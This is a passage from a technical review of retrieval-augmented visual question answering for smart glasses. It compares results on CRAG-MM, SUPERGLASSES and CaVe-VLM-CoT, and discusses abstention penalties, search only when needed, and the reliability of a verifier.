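| Meituan's Task 1 winner | Leaderboard | 18.1% | 10.8% | 63% |
| y3h2, Task 1 | Private test set | 8.8% | 5.2% | 63% |
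| "Winning team" | Private test set | 29.3% | 9.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini with both search tools | Public test set | 48.7% | 17.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5 with its own web search | Public test set | 62.7% | 30.5% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues don't name the "winning team". Its figures could belong to db3, the overall prizewinner for first-person images, but db3 came second in both single-question tasks and doesn't give these figures in its own paper. The test sets also differ, and GPT-5 could search the live web, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

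GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini have almost the same truthfulness, 32.2% and 31.5%. GPT-5's share of right answers was 14.0 points higher, but its share of wrong answers was also 13.3 points higher, so the two differences nearly cancel out. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer GPT-5, while someone who will act on it immediately might prefer GPT-5 mini.

The ranking also depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer loses c points, GPT-5 scores 62.7 − 30.5c and the unnamed winner scores 29.3 − 9.6c, so the winner scores higher once c is above about 1.6. GPT-5 scores worse than a system that never answers once c is above about 2.1, and the winner scores worse than such a system once c is above about 3.1.

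Frequent abstention is more of a problem in conversations. CRAG-MM ends a conversation after two failures in a row, because a real user would probably give up, and it counts "I don't know" as a failure. The winning system's conversations ended early 65.9% of the time, compared with 26.9% for GPT-5.

### Searching only when necessary

*SUPERGLASSES* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, has 2,422 similar questions, with photographs all taken by smart glasses. It also includes records of the searches that people used to answer the questions. Of the existing models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 43.0% accuracy without search.

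Plain retrieval did more harm here than in CRUISE's small test. Llama 3.2 11B answered 23.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval, but only 17.1% with image search, 13.5% with text search and 14.8% with both.

Jiang and colleagues' own system, SUPERLENS, first decides whether the model can answer without searching. If it can't, an object detector crops the relevant objects for the image search, and a language model splits the question into simpler text searches. The accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-7B was:

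| Retrieval | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| Always, with plain image and text search | 16.5% |
| Always, with cropping and split questions | 32.0% |
| Only when needed, with cropping and split questions | 44.1% |

Better searches only made up for the harm that plain retrieval had caused. Performance rose above that of using no retrieval when the model could also skip the search. CRUISE's router makes a similar decision from the text of the question alone, whereas SUPERLENS also uses the image.

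SUPERLENS answered about 26 more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no search engine. The benchmark measures only accuracy, so a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. SUPERLENS may well have a negative score under CRAG-MM's rule, since it gets more than half of the questions wrong if it answers them all.

### Searching again after a failed check

A system can also respond to a failed check by looking for better evidence. Rao, Raza and Ramachandram (2026), in *CaVe-VLM-CoT*, built a system that does this:

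1. A language model writes search queries, including at least one for each possible answer.
2. The system searches a local collection and the web.
3. A vision-language model reasons towards an answer and cites the evidence for each step.
4. A separate model adds missing citations where a passage matches a claim closely enough.
5. A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, checks the cited claims against the evidence and the image.
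6. If it finds a serious error, it passes the failed claim, the reason and a suggested search back to the first stage. The system makes up to three attempts.

Suppose the reasoning gives the kettle's capacity as 1.7 litres and cites a page that gives 1.5. CRUISE would abstain if its check caught the error, but this system would search again with a note about the mismatch.

On 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions from ScienceQA, accuracy was 73.0% without retrieval, 70.4% with retrieval and 87.1% with the full system. Rao and colleagues attribute the full system's gain mainly to the verifier's feedback and the new searches it prompted.

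The verifier's results make this hard to accept without another test. Its decisions were correct only 52.5% of the time, and its feedback was useful in 27.4% of cases. With a smaller verifier, none of the feedback was useful, but the full system still scored 4.3 points higher than plain retrieval, so some of the improvement must have another source.

The verifier may have been answering the questions itself. It is much larger than the model that writes the reasoning, and it can propose its own answer when it rejects one. Rao and colleagues describe cases in which its verdict overrode a right answer, so it could presumably replace wrong ones too. They didn't test Qwen2.5-VL-32B alone on the same questions, a comparison that would show how much the repeated searches add.

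The retrieved text supported only 40.8% of the reasoning steps on ScienceQA, so the higher accuracy also doesn't mean that the reasoning was based on the evidence. The unsupported steps may have been true, but a user couldn't verify them from the evidence.

The local collection consisted of ScienceQA's own lecture texts, which suit its questions unusually well. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the system used the same collection and the web. Its accuracy was 55.2%, and the share of reasoning steps with support fell to 15.3%. Both tests were multiple-choice, and neither rewarded the system for declining to answer. Questions from smart-glasses wearers don't come with answer options to search for, so the results don't show how well repeated searching would work on the glasses.
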